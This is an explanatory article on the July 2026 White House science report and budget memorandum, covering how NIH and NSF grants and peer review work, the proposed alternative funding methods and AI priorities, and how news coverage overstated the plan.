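# The 2026 White House proposal to fund US research through individual scientists, AI and alternatives to peer review

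## How the United States funds research and how the proposal arose

On 21 July 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on research, published *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026). The report asks federal agencies to fund more individual scientists, to add other ways of choosing projects besides a review panel's vote, and to prepare research for artificial intelligence. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, thinks the panels favor safe ideas. Many scientists fear that weakening the panels will let political appointees choose projects. A day after the report came out, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, published *New Trump Administration Report Sets the Stage for Further Political Interference* (2026), which called the administration's actions a "grave threat" to independent science.

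Peer review here means that other scientists judge research proposals before a funder decides. Journals also use peer review, but for finished papers. The phrase "slow consensus peer review" comes from *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026), the White House press release that accompanied the report. Collins (2026) used the phrase in a headline, in *White House wants to shift billions of dollars of research funding away*.

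### One grant, from application to payment

The R01 is the most common grant for independent research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It typically pays about $250,000 a year for a project that the scientist has specified in advance. NIH has a budget of $48 billion and supplies nearly half of federal spending on basic research, according to *Why U.S. science funding needs reform* (Vergano, 2026).

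According to OSTP, a young scientist spends two to four months on the application. She needs preliminary data from the project she wants funded, and her university reviews the draft before submission. The university is formally the applicant, and she is its "principal investigator". Federal agencies also check that an application answers the call for proposals. Kelly S. Mix, of the University of Maryland, once had a proposal rejected at this stage because one paragraph was missing.

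NIH then sends the application to a review panel, called a "study section", of outside scientists, mostly professors, who work in or near the field. Usually three of them read it closely and give it preliminary scores from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). The panel sets aside the weaker applications, often about half, without discussion. It debates the rest, and every member without a conflict of interest scores each one for its likely overall impact. NIH averages those scores and multiplies by ten, so the final score runs from 10 (best) to 90 (worst). For an R01, NIH usually also calculates a percentile, which ranks the application against others the same panel has recently reviewed.

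The averaging is a large part of what people mean when they complain about consensus. If nineteen members of a panel give an application a 4 and the twentieth, who thinks it could remake the field, gives it a 1, the result is about 39 instead of 40.

The panel's scores go to a program officer, the NIH employee who runs the funding program in that area. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes the job in *Key Practices for Scientific Program Managers* (2024) as managing the selection of awards, monitoring the ones under way and coordinating with researchers. The program officer recommends which applications to fund, an advisory council gives them a second review, and the director of the NIH institute concerned makes the decision. In practice, many institutes long treated a cut-off percentile, the "payline", as nearly binding, so the panel's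 score largely determined which applications were funded. OSTP writes that an applicant who submits in February will be lucky to have an answer by the end of the year. Some grants take up to 20 months.

NIH pays the scientist's university, whereas the proposal is to fund individual scientists. A scientist who changes jobs can normally take an R01 grant along only if the old university gives it up and NIH agrees.

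The payment covers direct and indirect costs. Direct costs are the project's own expenses, such as salaries, supplies and equipment. Indirect costs pay the university for buildings, administration and shared services, at a rate that each university negotiates with the government. McKenzie (2026), in *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up*, gives the example of a 50% rate, which lets a university collect up to 50 cents on top of each eligible dollar of direct costs. On $250,000 of eligible costs, that adds $125,000, so overhead makes up a third of the $375,000 award. OSTP puts the negotiated rates at major institutions at 50 to 60% and the effective rates at closer to 40%. The effective rates are lower because some direct costs, such as large equipment, do not count toward the calculation.

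Researchers can face new demands even after winning a grant. Vergano describes Michael Green, a doctoral student at Duke University with a 2024 NIH grant. In July 2025 his grant officer gave him a week to remove "any DEI language" (diversity, equity and inclusion) from the project, but could not tell him what that covered. Four months after he made changes, he was still waiting.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields outside clinical medicine, gives its program officers more discretion. Reviewers rate a proposal from excellent to poor, either in a panel or in separate written reviews. They judge its intellectual merit and its "broader impacts", meaning its benefit to society. NSF computes no percentile and has no outside council to vote on each round of grants. The program officer considers the reviews and the balance of the whole program, then makes a recommendation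 that a division director normally has to approve. For some urgent or exploratory work, the program officer can skip the outside panel, a power that OSTP considers underused.

### What the $200 billion contains

This process governs only a minority of federal research money. OSTP puts the annual portfolio at about $200 billion, and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026) reports $199.3 billion for research and development, including facilities and major equipment, in fiscal year 2024.

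| Purpose | All R&D, 2024 ($ billion) | Share of total | Basic research alone ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National defense | 105.7 | 53% | 2.8 |
| Health | 47.2 | 24% | 22.7 |
| General science | 15.7 | 8% | 12.1 |
| Space | 10.2 | 5% | 4.3 |
| Energy | 6.1 | 3% | under 0.1 |
| Everything else | 14.4 | 7% | 2.9 |

Basic research seeks understanding without a specific application in mind. Applied research seeks the knowledge to meet a specific need, and development turns knowledge into working devices, materials and systems. Defense research money goes overwhelmingly to development. The Defense Department's main research accounts held $96.7 billion in 2024, of which only $10.2 billion paid for basic or applied research. About $77 billion went to advanced technology, prototypes and the engineering of weapons and other systems, and the rest to management and support. The department buys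 development work under contract, without having panels of professors score the designs.

The share of the $200 billion that peer review allocates has to be estimated, because the official tables sort spending by purpose and type of work and don't show how agencies chose projects.

The trade publication Instrument Business Outlook's *Federal R&D Obligations for the NIH Decline in FY24* reports federal commitments of $47.4 billion for basic research, $51.1 billion for applied research and $97.0 billion for development in 2024. If outside reviewers had judged all the research, they would have covered about half of the total. The true share must be well below that, because federal laboratories do much of the work themselves. GAO found that about a third of all R&D commitments in fiscal year 2021 stayed inside the government. Program managers also pick the teams at the Defense Advanced Research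 Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's agency for high-risk technology.

Peer-reviewed funding can be estimated by adding up what each agency awards, starting with NIH and NSF, which use panels most. NIH spends roughly four fifths of its budget on outside research and awards nearly all of that money, about $38 billion, after panel review. NSF's budget is about $9 billion. The research chapter of the president's 2009 budget, the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Research and Development*, reports that NSF funds nearly all of its research through competitive peer review. Excluding NSF's education programs and running costs, the two agencies account for about $45 billion. Competitive grants from NASA, the Energy and Agriculture Departments and the military's basic research offices add several billion more.

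That suggests roughly $50 billion a year, a quarter of the $200 billion, though the estimate could easily be off by $10 billion in either direction. A reform of review panels would mainly affect NIH and NSF, and through them universities. Agencies already distribute most of the other $150 billion without a panel.

Peer review is also used only in the last of a series of funding decisions. Elected officials, senior civil servants and congressional staff first divide the money among national goals and agencies through a political process, as the National Academies have described. Technical experts inside the agencies then choose among projects, often with advice from outside scientists.

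### Vannevar Bush and the linear model

The US system of government-funded university research dates from the end of the Second World War. President Franklin Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, how the country should organize science in peacetime. Bush's answer, *Science: The Endless Frontier*, reached President Harry Truman in July 1945. Bush argued that private funders would neglect some research in which the public had a strong interest, and that the economy needed "a stream of new scientific knowledge" (quoted in the National Science Board's *U.S. Basic Research*). His report eventually led to the creation of NSF in 1950 (Physics World, *Critics deride US administration's golden age of science report*, 2026).

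Later writers used the term "linear model" for the view of progress in Bush's report, in which basic research leads to applied research, then development, then products. The model implies that universities pursue understanding without worrying about its use, industry makes the products, and the government's main job is to support basic research. OSTP says this was a simplification even in 1945 and is a poor description now, because engineering problems so often raise new scientific questions. Its examples include the transistor, which came out of a corporate laboratory. It also says American companies now spend around $700 billion a year on R&D, more than three times what government and higher education spend together.

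Most historians of technology would agree with the point about the linear model. It is less relevant to peer review than its place in the report suggests, because a panel can judge a proposal with a practical aim as easily as one without.

Long after Vannevar Bush's day, the White House under President George W. Bush was still defending peer review, this time against members of Congress who were writing grants for particular universities into spending bills. These "earmarks" grew from $296 million in 1996 to an estimated $1.67 billion in 2001, according to the 2003 budget's chapter *Research and Development*. The 2009 budget backed a competitive process "refereed by scientists" as the best way to find the top research. It responded to the complaint that panels miss unusual ideas by listing remedies the government already had: DARPA, a set-aside for riskier projects at NSF, and NIH's Pioneer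 Award, which backs promising people. In 2026, OSTP also holds up DARPA and the Pioneer Award as models, but wants many more programs like them.

### From Trump's letter to the July report

The report began with a letter that President Donald Trump wrote to Kratsios on 26 March 2025, after the Senate had confirmed Kratsios. Trump openly modeled it on Roosevelt's letter to Bush and asked three questions: how to keep the lead in technologies such as AI, quantum information science and nuclear power; how to revitalize American research; and how to make sure all Americans benefit. Under the second question, he asked for less paperwork and "innovative models for funding and sharing scientific research". He did not mention peer review.

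In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It lists nine properties that federal science should have, including reproducibility, transparency, openness about error and uncertainty, hypotheses that evidence could refute, and unbiased peer review. The order applies to research that agencies conduct and to the science they rely on in their decisions. Few scientists object to the list, but critics objected to how it would be enforced. The order has a senior appointee in each agency handle alleged violations, which critics saw as a way for politicians to overrule findings they disliked. OSTP now wants agencies to enforce these standards across all federally funded research, and has added the argument that AI trained on a flawed scientific literature will entrench the flaws.

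Two more orders followed that year. The first, in August, gave political appointees a role in approving grants. The second, in November, started the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

NIH terminated nearly 5,900 grants in 2025, by Vergano's count, which affected how scientists received the administration's talk of reform. But reform also had support outside the administration. Francis Collins, a former head of NIH, told Vergano that a return to the old framework would not be enough and that the upheaval might be a chance to fix long-standing problems. Vergano's article appeared in June 2026, five weeks before the report.

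OSTP published the report with a memorandum on research priorities for fiscal year 2028, signed by Kratsios and Russ Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget. The next day Kratsios appeared before the science committee of the House of Representatives. McKenzie reports that Republicans broadly welcomed the plans, while Democrats asked whether OSTP was already overriding NSF's decisions about grants. Kratsios denied that OSTP had any part in reviewing individual NSF grants. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, replied that his office had information to the contrary. NSF did not respond when McKenzie asked whether political appointees now take part in its grant decisions.

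## What the report and the budget memorandum tell agencies to do

The report and the memorandum came out in a single file, and much of the news coverage treated them as a single plan, but they differ in audience and authority. *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026) is addressed to the president and offers recommendations to the government, universities, companies and philanthropies. No agency has to follow them. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) is addressed to the heads of agencies and mainly concerns their budgets for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. The memorandum carries more weight because Vought's office decides what each agency may ask Congress for.

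### One order among many suggestions

The White House sends agencies a memorandum of this kind every year. It usually sends it in August, while agencies prepare their next budgets, according to *White House Issues FY27 Science and Technology Priorities* (2025) by FABBS, a federation of societies for the behavioral and brain sciences. The 2026 memorandum is 20 pages long, and nearly all of its instructions use the word "should", often with an escape clause. Agencies "should consider" fast grants "where authorized and consistent with available resources". They "are encouraged" to favor the physical sciences. They should "assess whether" to build up metascience, the empirical study of how research is funded and done.

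On the last page of the budget memorandum, Kratsios and Vought order the head of every agency with at least $3 billion of research and development money in fiscal year 2026 to send them an action plan within 90 days, by 19 October 2026. The plan must give specific actions, a timetable and the offices responsible for each of four "priority practices": new ways of funding research, better ways of finding talent, studying which kinds of funding work, and closer ties with industry and the states. The word "shall" appears only twice in the memorandum, both times on that page.

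Kratsios and Vought tell agencies to write a plan, which is much less demanding than telling them to change how grants work. The actions that would count include pilot projects and even "statements to the research community", so an agency that wanted to do very little could probably comply on paper. But it would then have to defend its next budget to Vought's office, which makes a "should" from him stronger than one from Kratsios alone.

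The $3 billion threshold covers the agencies that matter most for science. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, written for members of Congress, lists the Defense Department, NIH, the Energy Department, NASA and NSF as the five largest research funders, and all five are well above the threshold. Agencies below the threshold do not have to submit anything. The White House press release omits the threshold and refers to "Federal R&D agencies" in general, and the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases "Science* passed that version on to the university's researchers.

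The action plans cover only the four practices, and Kratsios and Vought expressly put budget matters "outside the scope". Cobb (2026), in *OSTP Releases "Science*, a summary for a federation of biology societies, says the plans cover all nine of the memorandum's priorities and the 2028 budget. This second misreading is more consequential than the first. The practices concern how to fund research, while the rest of the memorandum concerns which fields, national missions, AI projects and facilities to fund, and the two parts follow different schedules.

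The plans are supposed to show how agencies can apply the new practices while spending their 2026 and 2027 budgets. An agency that already has the legal power to make fast grants can make more of them without a new vote in Congress. The plans can change little about 2026 spending, because that fiscal year ended 19 days before they were due, although some research money stays available for a second year. Changing what agencies fund takes much longer. Agencies send their 2028 requests to OMB in the autumn of 2026, OMB revises them, the president sends Congress a combined request early in 2027, and Congress then sets its own amounts. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress typically spreads research money over nine of its twelve regular spending bills, so no single decision determines how the whole $200 billion is spent.

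### The funding practices and their terms

The memorandum is more specific about some practices than about others, and the wording gets weaker as the ideas get less familiar.

| Practice | Terms | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Long grants | Ideally five years or more, with the whole cost committed in the first year | "should develop proposals" for the 2028 budget |
| Fast grants | An application of a few pages and a decision in under a month | "should consider" |
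| Prizes | At least $3 of private money for each federal dollar | "should expand" |
| Golden tickets | One reviewer can recommend a proposal that the panel may not pass | "could include", among ideas to study and pilot |
| Regranting | Working scientists receive money to award to others | "could include", among ideas to study and pilot |
| Portable fellowships | The recipient chooses the institution and keeps the money after a move | "should prioritize" |
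| Metascience units | Staff who test funding methods, placed high enough to change the agency | "should assess whether to establish" |
| Program officers | More discretion to define problems and choose a set of projects | "should consider approaches" |

**Long grants.** Agencies have usually paid for a multi-year grant in annual installments, each from that year's budget. Kratsios and Vought want the whole sum set aside at the start, so that scientists do not need quick results to keep their funding. They do not discuss how the switch would temporarily reduce the number of new grants. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year on five-year grants worth $250,000 a year, and starts 80 new ones annually. In the year it switches, it still owes $80 million on older grants. The remaining $20 million would have covered the first year of 80 new grants, but it can fully fund only 16, at $1.25 million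 each. The number rises as the older grants run out, and returns to 80 in the fifth year. Over the first four years, the agency makes 160 new grants instead of 320.

Although these grants are described as "fully funded", the agency is also to set performance metrics, hold periodic reviews, and withdraw and redirect the money "if needed". A scientist's freedom in practice would depend on who conducts the reviews and how often.

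**Fast grants** would pay for preliminary, exploratory or urgent work, in amounts that suit a proof of concept. The memorandum's target is a decision within a month, while an ordinary grant can take a year or more. Agencies could meet part of that target with powers they already have. Kratsios's model in the report is a private program that made decisions in 48 hours on applications that took half an hour to write.

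**Prizes.** Unlike a grant, which funds effort, a prize pays for a result. Under the 3:1 target, a $10 million federal prize should draw at least $30 million of private money. Agencies are to specify the outcome and leave the method open. They can add other rewards, such as a promise to buy the product or access to federal test sites. Kratsios concedes in the report that prizes are a poor fit for open-ended research, where nobody can define the winning result in advance.

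**Golden tickets.** A golden ticket would let the one enthusiast in the earlier example of a panel of twenty put the proposal forward despite hardly moving its average score. Kratsios takes the idea from a private Danish foundation that gives such a ticket to individual reviewers, and NSF has begun a pilot. The memorandum's wording differs slightly from the report's. It would give the tickets to "individual agency technical reviewers", which might mean the outside scientists on a panel or the agency's own staff. Giving them to staff would be quite a different reform, because it would move the choice from scientists in the field to the government. On either reading the reviewer can only "recommend" a proposal, so the agency still makes the decision.

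Kratsios outlines two forms of regranting in the report. An agency could fund organizations that specialize in picking projects, or it could give many scientists a small sum each to pass on to someone outside their own institution. The reasoning is that scientists often hear of promising work before funders do.

The memorandum groups golden tickets and regranting with several other experiments. One is the advance market commitment, a promise to buy something that does not exist yet. Another is quadratic funding, in which many people make small contributions to proposals they like and the funder adds more money. To score a proposal, the funder adds the square roots of its contributions and squares the total. A proposal with 100 backers who give $1 each scores (100 × √1)² = 10,000, while a proposal with a single backer who gives $100 scores (√100)² = 100. The funder divides its money according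 to these scores, which favor proposals with many backers. Kratsios says in the report that evidence for using quadratic funding in science is still "pending". The memorandum also mentions "eigenfunding", without defining it. Agencies are to explore all of these with OMB and OSTP, and to stay within their legal powers and conflict-of-interest rules.

**Portable fellowships.** The memorandum tells agencies to favor programs that "distribute funding directly to students and researchers". The model is NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program, which gives doctoral students three years of support that they can take to another university. This is the memorandum's closest match to the headlines about paying scientists instead of universities.

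The instruction applies only to "workforce programs", such as fellowships and training. Neither document proposes making scientists, instead of their universities, the legal recipients of ordinary research grants like the R01. Even the programs that Kratsios praises as models involve the institution. NSF pays a fellow's university an allowance toward tuition and fees, and NIH's Pioneer Award formally goes to the winner's employer. Fellows would gain bargaining power, because a university that can lose a fellow and the fellow's money at any time has a reason to treat the fellow well. Kratsios and Vought say they want institutions to compete in this way.

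They also recommend that agencies choose fellows more on evidence of technical ability, such as reasoning tests, competitions and engineering portfolios, and less on essays and referrals from institutions. They suggest SAT scores as one way to find overlooked talent. Fellows might owe some service afterward, defined broadly enough to include academic research or starting a company.

**Metascience units.** In the report, Kratsios wants every federal science agency to have a unit that reports directly to the agency's head and can make program offices take part in experiments. Without that power, he expects the units to "devolve into compliance operations producing reports". One experiment he proposes would have NIH choose at random which study sections get golden tickets, and then compare the projects they fund. The memorandum mentions only "capabilities" at "a sufficiently high level", and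 does not mention compelling anyone to take part. It does add a useful requirement that agencies track applicants who narrowly missed out as well as those who won, because an agency that follows only its winners can't tell whether its choices made any difference.

Kratsios and Vought want agencies to recruit leading scientists, engineers, entrepreneurs and philanthropists as program officers for limited terms, and to give them "genuine discretion" over which problems to tackle and which projects to combine. DARPA works this way. This practice could reduce the role of review panels more than any other in the memorandum, because an officer with real discretion can overrule a panel's ranking without a golden ticket. NSF's officers already have some of this freedom, and NIH's have much less.

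In the memorandum, Kratsios and Vought also ask agencies to support new kinds of institution to fill what they see as a gap in "mid-scale science", work that needs a coordinated team of ten to a hundred people. In the report, Kratsios estimates that such projects cost tens of millions of dollars over about five years. His examples of who might do them are NSF's X-Labs (independent teams outside universities) and focused research organizations (nonprofits that remove one technical obstacle and then close down). Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to "consider" these models and to prefer projects to which companies, charities or states contribute money. That preference could favor applied work, since companies have more reason to share the cost of research they can use.

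One of the most contentious recommendations in Kratsios's report is to "rein in" the indirect costs that universities collect on federal grants and put the money into scientific infrastructure. His memorandum with Vought gives agencies no instruction about this, which may be because of the law. The administration tried in 2025 to cap indirect cost rates at 15% at four agencies, but judges blocked the caps and Congress has since temporarily forbidden them, according to the trade publication Higher Ed Dive.

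### What they ask for on AI

Kratsios and Vought tell agencies to treat the Genesis Mission as "a central R&D priority" and to propose AI projects in their 2028 budgets. They are mostly interested in using AI for other sciences. Because private companies already spend so much on AI itself, they want agencies to fund what industry is unlikely to pay for, and to turn down projects that add AI for small gains or with no clear reason. The main items are:

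- **Scientific foundation models.** A foundation model is a large AI model that its developers train on broad data, so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Agencies would support versions for particular sciences, such as materials or biotechnology, and share them with researchers.
- **Datasets.** Agencies should open their own data and reward scientists who share records that they would otherwise throw away, including those of failed experiments.
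- **Automated laboratories.** AI systems would propose a hypothesis, run the experiment with robots, interpret the result and choose the next experiment. Agencies should also use their buying power to get instruments with open interfaces and standard data formats.
- **Computing.** Students, individual scientists and small teams should find it easier to get time on federal machines.

The report proposes using AI to check research results, but the memorandum doesn't include this in its instructions to agencies. Kratsios describes software agents that would read a submitted paper, rebuild the computing environment its authors used, rerun the analysis and compare the output with the published claims. He would have journals and grant offices connect to such a system, and would offer prizes to people who replicate or refute influential papers. He calls this a necessary partner to the Genesis Mission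 because, he argues, AI makes plausible results easier to produce but no easier to check. The memorandum's omission is therefore odd, given that it asks in detail for the use of AI to generate results.

Neither document tells agencies to let AI choose grants, though two passages near the end of the report come close. Kratsios suggests that the checking system "could tomorrow judge which machine-generated hypotheses merit experimental resources". He also imagines a market in which AI agents bid for research tasks, hire automated laboratories and post small bounties, while people decide which breakthroughs deserve large ones. He adds that none of this exists in a mature form. These passages may indicate where Kratsios would like funding to go, but he and Vought did not turn either into guidance.

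### From the life sciences to the physical sciences and engineering

Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to spend more on the physical sciences, computer science, mathematics and engineering, and to give these fields a larger share of research funding. This change could move more money than any of the others, though it got less attention than AI or peer review. They observe that the government spends more on research than ever, but that much of the growth outside defense has gone to the life sciences, and that physics, chemistry and engineering have a shrinking share.

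Agencies are also asked to spend a larger share on "foundational research", which includes basic research and "use-inspired" work, or research that seeks understanding with a practical problem in mind. Each agency should report how its money divides between research and development, and name the programs it would use to shift toward earlier-stage work. An agency that wants to expand late-stage development significantly should explain why the work would not happen without federal support.

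The memorandum tells agencies to put foundational research in the biological sciences ahead of "the life sciences", a broader category that it describes as "not focused on foundational research". The preferred fields include genetics, neuroscience, microbiology and cell biology. The broader category normally also includes medical and agricultural research, so clinical studies and much work on particular diseases would rank lower. About half of federal health research and development money in 2024 went to something other than basic research, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Some of that work would still qualify as use-inspired, but the memorandum doesn't specify how agencies should draw the line.

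This preference is sharper than the previous year's. The White House (2025) memorandum for fiscal year 2027 told agencies to prioritize "the physical, biological, and engineering sciences", with biology on an equal footing. The 2028 version lists preferred topics under five headings: physics, chemistry and materials, mathematics and computing, engineering, and biology. The social sciences and climate science are on none of the lists. Agencies may still fund them, but they can't cite the lists to defend that funding to OMB.

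The shift has no dollar or percentage target and must take place "within budget guidance levels", meaning the totals that OMB has already set, so giving one field a larger share leaves less for others. An agency's mission also limits what it can shift. NIH can move money from clinical research to cell biology, but its mission is health, so it cannot become a physics funder. A large transfer from medicine to physics would require the president to request less for NIH and more for NSF or the Energy Department, and Congress to agree.

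*OSTP Releases Report and Recommendations for Reshaping Scientific Enterprise*, by Pierce for the Association of American Medical Colleges, reports a concern among scientists that the administration could use the documents to justify further cuts at NIH. The memorandum does not call for such cuts, but it provides an argument for them.

Other parts of the memorandum are in tension with its request for earlier-stage work. Kratsios and Vought also want a lunar base, a demonstration of commercial fusion power by the mid-2030s, new semiconductor technologies and more research on manufacturing. They would support these missions "across every stage", through to demonstration. An agency could meet these requests by spending more on late-stage development, which Kratsios and Vought elsewhere tell agencies to justify.

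### How the headlines compare with the text

The *Wall Street Journal* covered the guidance on the day it was published. In *White House to Redirect Billions in Research Funds Toward AI*, Ramkumar (2026) wrote that the administration would support individual scientists and the use of AI "rather than universities", and that the guidance could further hurt large universities. The article's wording on the money is more careful than its headline, stating accurately that the directives "will help shape" a research budget of roughly $200 billion a year.

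As other outlets picked up the story, they described a plan to shape the research budget as a plan to move it. Political Wire's *Trump Shifts Research Funds to AI* (2026) used "Shifts" in its title but quoted Ramkumar's sentence. Fox News' *Trump to REDIRECT $200B in research funds* said the *Journal* had reported a plan to take the whole $200 billion away from colleges. In TechRadar, Collins described plans to shift "around $200 billion dollars" to individual scientists and an AI initiative. In the *South China Morning Post* article *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists*, Chow (2026) wrote that the United States would direct its research budget of that size away from colleges, and attributed this to the report.

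Kratsios uses the $200 billion figure for all government spending on research and development, and argues that agencies should manage it more deliberately. The report does not propose taking the $200 billion from colleges, which never received the whole amount because more than half is defense money. Neither document specifies a sum to move from universities to individuals, or from peer review to AI.

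The claims about peer review were also exaggerated, partly by the White House itself. Its press release refers to "slow consensus peer review", a phrase that appears in neither the report nor the memorandum. In the report, Kratsios recommends moving "beyond consensus-driven peer review" to a wider choice of methods. He credits peer review with a long record of telling good science from bad, but faults it for failing to separate the exceptional from the merely good. The memorandum, which agencies have to work from and which comes closest to having legal force, is milder still. It keeps peer review, which it says "excels at advancing established lines of inquiry", but says the government should "supplement" it with methods better suited to risky ideas, young scientists and work between disciplines.

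Collins also confused peer review at journals with peer review of grant applications. He defended peer review as a way to spot errors and misinformation in research, which is the job of journals, not grant panels. Kratsios criticizes journals elsewhere in the report, but he does not propose that scientists stop checking one another's results. Collins also suggested that the government would probably vet the individual scientists for agreeable conclusions. This is a prediction about how officials would behave, and neither document provides for it. He did tell readers that the report was only a suggestion and that Congress controls the budget, which the Fox News summary left out.

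Still, the *Journal* describes the policy's general direction well. The first of the report's four goals is to put "the individual scientist over legacy institutions", and Kratsios plainly has universities in mind above all. He spoke more bluntly at the House hearing on 22 July, saying that the administration wanted more money to go to individuals and private companies and less to universities, according to a *New York Times* account relayed by Higher Ed Dive. He also said that it would focus on areas such as robotics, AI and nuclear energy, and move away from the life sciences. Higher Ed Dive probably gave the fairest short description of any outlet when it wrote that the administration plans to shift "some of" the $200 billion away from academic institutions.

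On the day of the hearing, Kratsios said that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026). This commitment supports the word "billions", though it comes from an announcement and not from the documents. The announcement alone does not show that the money will come at universities' expense, since some of it could go to university researchers. But Kratsios told the same committee that total federal funding for research was set to fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). If the total shrinks while AI gets more, other research has to get less.

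## The administration's case

Kratsios had made much of his argument more than a year before the report. In a May 2025 speech, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the National Academy of Sciences*, he said that "more money has not meant more scientific discovery", and that signs of a slowdown should prompt the government to try new ways of funding research. The report repeats the second point almost word for word, but adds "serious competition from abroad" as another reason to experiment.

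His case against relying on review panels has five steps:

1. A funder cannot directly observe how promising a proposal is. This is a factual claim.
2. Panels can tell good proposals from bad ones, but they struggle to tell exceptional proposals from good ones. This is also factual.
3. Averaging lets a few objections cancel out strong enthusiasm, so panels tend to fund the least divisive ideas. This is factual too, but how much it matters depends on how much risk the government ought to take, which is a value judgment.
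4. A panel shields officials from blame, so nobody pays a price for rejecting a breakthrough. This is a factual claim about incentives.
5. Agencies should therefore choose projects by several methods and measure how well each one works. This is a recommendation, and it needs both the facts and the value judgment.

### Why Kratsios wants several methods

Kratsios starts from mechanism design, a branch of economics that works backward from a desired outcome to the rules that would produce it. Economists have used it to allocate radio spectrum and to match new doctors with hospitals. Kratsios writes that the difficulty in research funding is that applicants have private information. A scientist may know that her preliminary results were lucky, or that she chose the project because it looked fundable, but she has an incentive to sound confident. Peer review is one response, since other experts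 in the field are harder to fool.

Semafor's technology reporter interviewed Kratsios in April 2026 and came away thinking that important research is easy to recognize but the "wrong" research is nearly impossible to identify. This fits Kratsios's view that funders have limited foresight, but it is also awkward for him, because an administration that wants to cut the wrong research has the same limits.

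Kratsios says that panels' judgments are too noisy to identify the very best work, and that the noise matters more as money gets scarcer. Suppose 100 scientists apply and the agency can fund ten. Reviewers may easily agree on the weakest fifty. But if the best twenty applications are within five points of each other, and a different set of reviewers would typically change a score by ten points, then which ten win depends largely on luck. If the agency could fund thirty, most of those twenty would get money even with an unlucky score.

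Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants*, an interview with Michael Lauer, who oversaw NIH's $32 billion program of outside research from 2015, describes a fall of this kind: NIH once funded 60% of applications and now funds just 10%. Much of the last part of that fall seems to be recent, since the chance was still about one in five before the current administration, according to Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*

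Averaging can also put a dull proposal ahead of a divisive one. Suppose all twenty members of an NIH panel give one proposal a 3, for a final score of 30. Ten of them give another proposal a 1 and the other ten give it a 6, for a final score of 35. Lower scores are better, so the first proposal wins, even though only the second had reviewers who thought it exceptional, and they made up half the panel.

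Kratsios is unhappy with that result because he thinks a few great discoveries are worth more than many solid papers. A funder who wants nearly every grant to produce something useful should be happy with it. Kratsios's view depends partly on a factual question, whether most of the value of science comes from a few discoveries, and partly on a value judgment about how many failed projects taxpayers should pay for to get one of them.

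The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, uses Katalin Karikó's career to illustrate the harm caution can do in *American Science Should Take a Lot More Risks* (2025). In the early 1990s Karikó, a biochemist, wanted to use messenger RNA to make cells produce their own medicines. NIH's reviewers were skeptical, she was denied one grant after another, and her career stalled. Her work later made the main Covid-19 vaccines possible and won her a Nobel Prize. One famous case, however powerful, doesn't show how often panels make this mistake, or how many of the other ideas they rejected deserved rejection.

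Kratsios argues that agencies keep using peer review despite these faults because officials' incentives are lopsided. An official may have to answer to Congress for a failed experiment, but hardly anyone notices a mediocre portfolio. If a panel made the choice, the official can attribute it to "the scientific community". Investors who keep making bad bets go bankrupt, whereas an agency that turns down a breakthrough usually never finds out. Kratsios cites no source for this account of officials' motives, or for the claim that panels favor the least divisive ideas.

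The best version of Kratsios's conclusion is that golden tickets and fast grants are useful if they make different mistakes from panels, even if they are no better on average. Suppose a panel would miss seven out of ten exceptional proposals, and another method would also miss seven out of ten, but for unrelated reasons. If an exceptional proposal went through both, they would both miss it only about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%). The budget is limited, so money for one method has to come from another, but an agency that relies on a single method has no other way to find the proposals that method misses. Kratsios compares relying on one method to having an army with only infantry.

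He also wants agencies to run experiments on their own methods, because he regards each method as a hypothesis. Some outside reformers emphasize this even more. Matt Faherty wrote *New Science's Report on the NSF* (2026), a long study for the nonprofit New Science, which wants new institutions for research. Faherty agrees that the agency favors overly conservative research and burdens scientists with bureaucracy, despite its reputation for being well run. But he thinks most proposed reforms can't currently be judged, because funders have run so few experiments and have no widely accepted measure of research quality. This lack of evidence is a good reason both to experiment and to avoid being confident about the results in advance.

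### Paperwork, age and overhead

Kratsios also argues that the grant system wastes scientists' time. His best-known figure is that researchers spend 44% of their time on administration, but the report variously describes this as half of researchers' time, nearly half of their "working hours", and nearly half of their federally funded research time.

Only the last description matches the source, a 2018 survey of faculty by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of federal agencies and research institutions. The survey asked scientists to estimate how they divided their time on federally funded research. The 44% includes writing proposals and progress reports as well as complying with regulations. A professor who works 50 hours a week, 20 of them on federal research, would spend about nine hours on these tasks, or 18% of the week.

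The Council on Governmental Relations, which represents research universities, counted at least 270 new federal requirements on research grants between 1991 and January 2025. Universities and the White House therefore agree in their complaint about paperwork, although they disagree about much else. Kratsios adds that the burden is unequal because the head of a large laboratory can hand paperwork to junior staff, while a scientist with a small new laboratory has to do it herself. He thinks the system ends up rewarding people who are good at administration.

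Kratsios uses old figures to show that NIH grantees have aged. The average grantee was 39 in 1980 and 51 in 2008, and the average first-time grantee went from 36 to 42. These numbers come from a 2011 paper by Kristin Matthews and colleagues in *PLOS One*. His chart of first-time grantees "today" uses NIH data that stop in 2016. The problem probably persists, since Statecraft puts the age at a first independent award in the mid-40s.

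Kratsios compares the age of 42 with the lower average age at which Nobel laureates in related fields did their prize-winning work. He infers that NIH makes many scientists wait until after their most creative years to lead their own projects, and that the long wait teaches them to choose safe ones. Anyone can check the ages, but it is much harder to establish that the wait causes scientists to choose safe projects.

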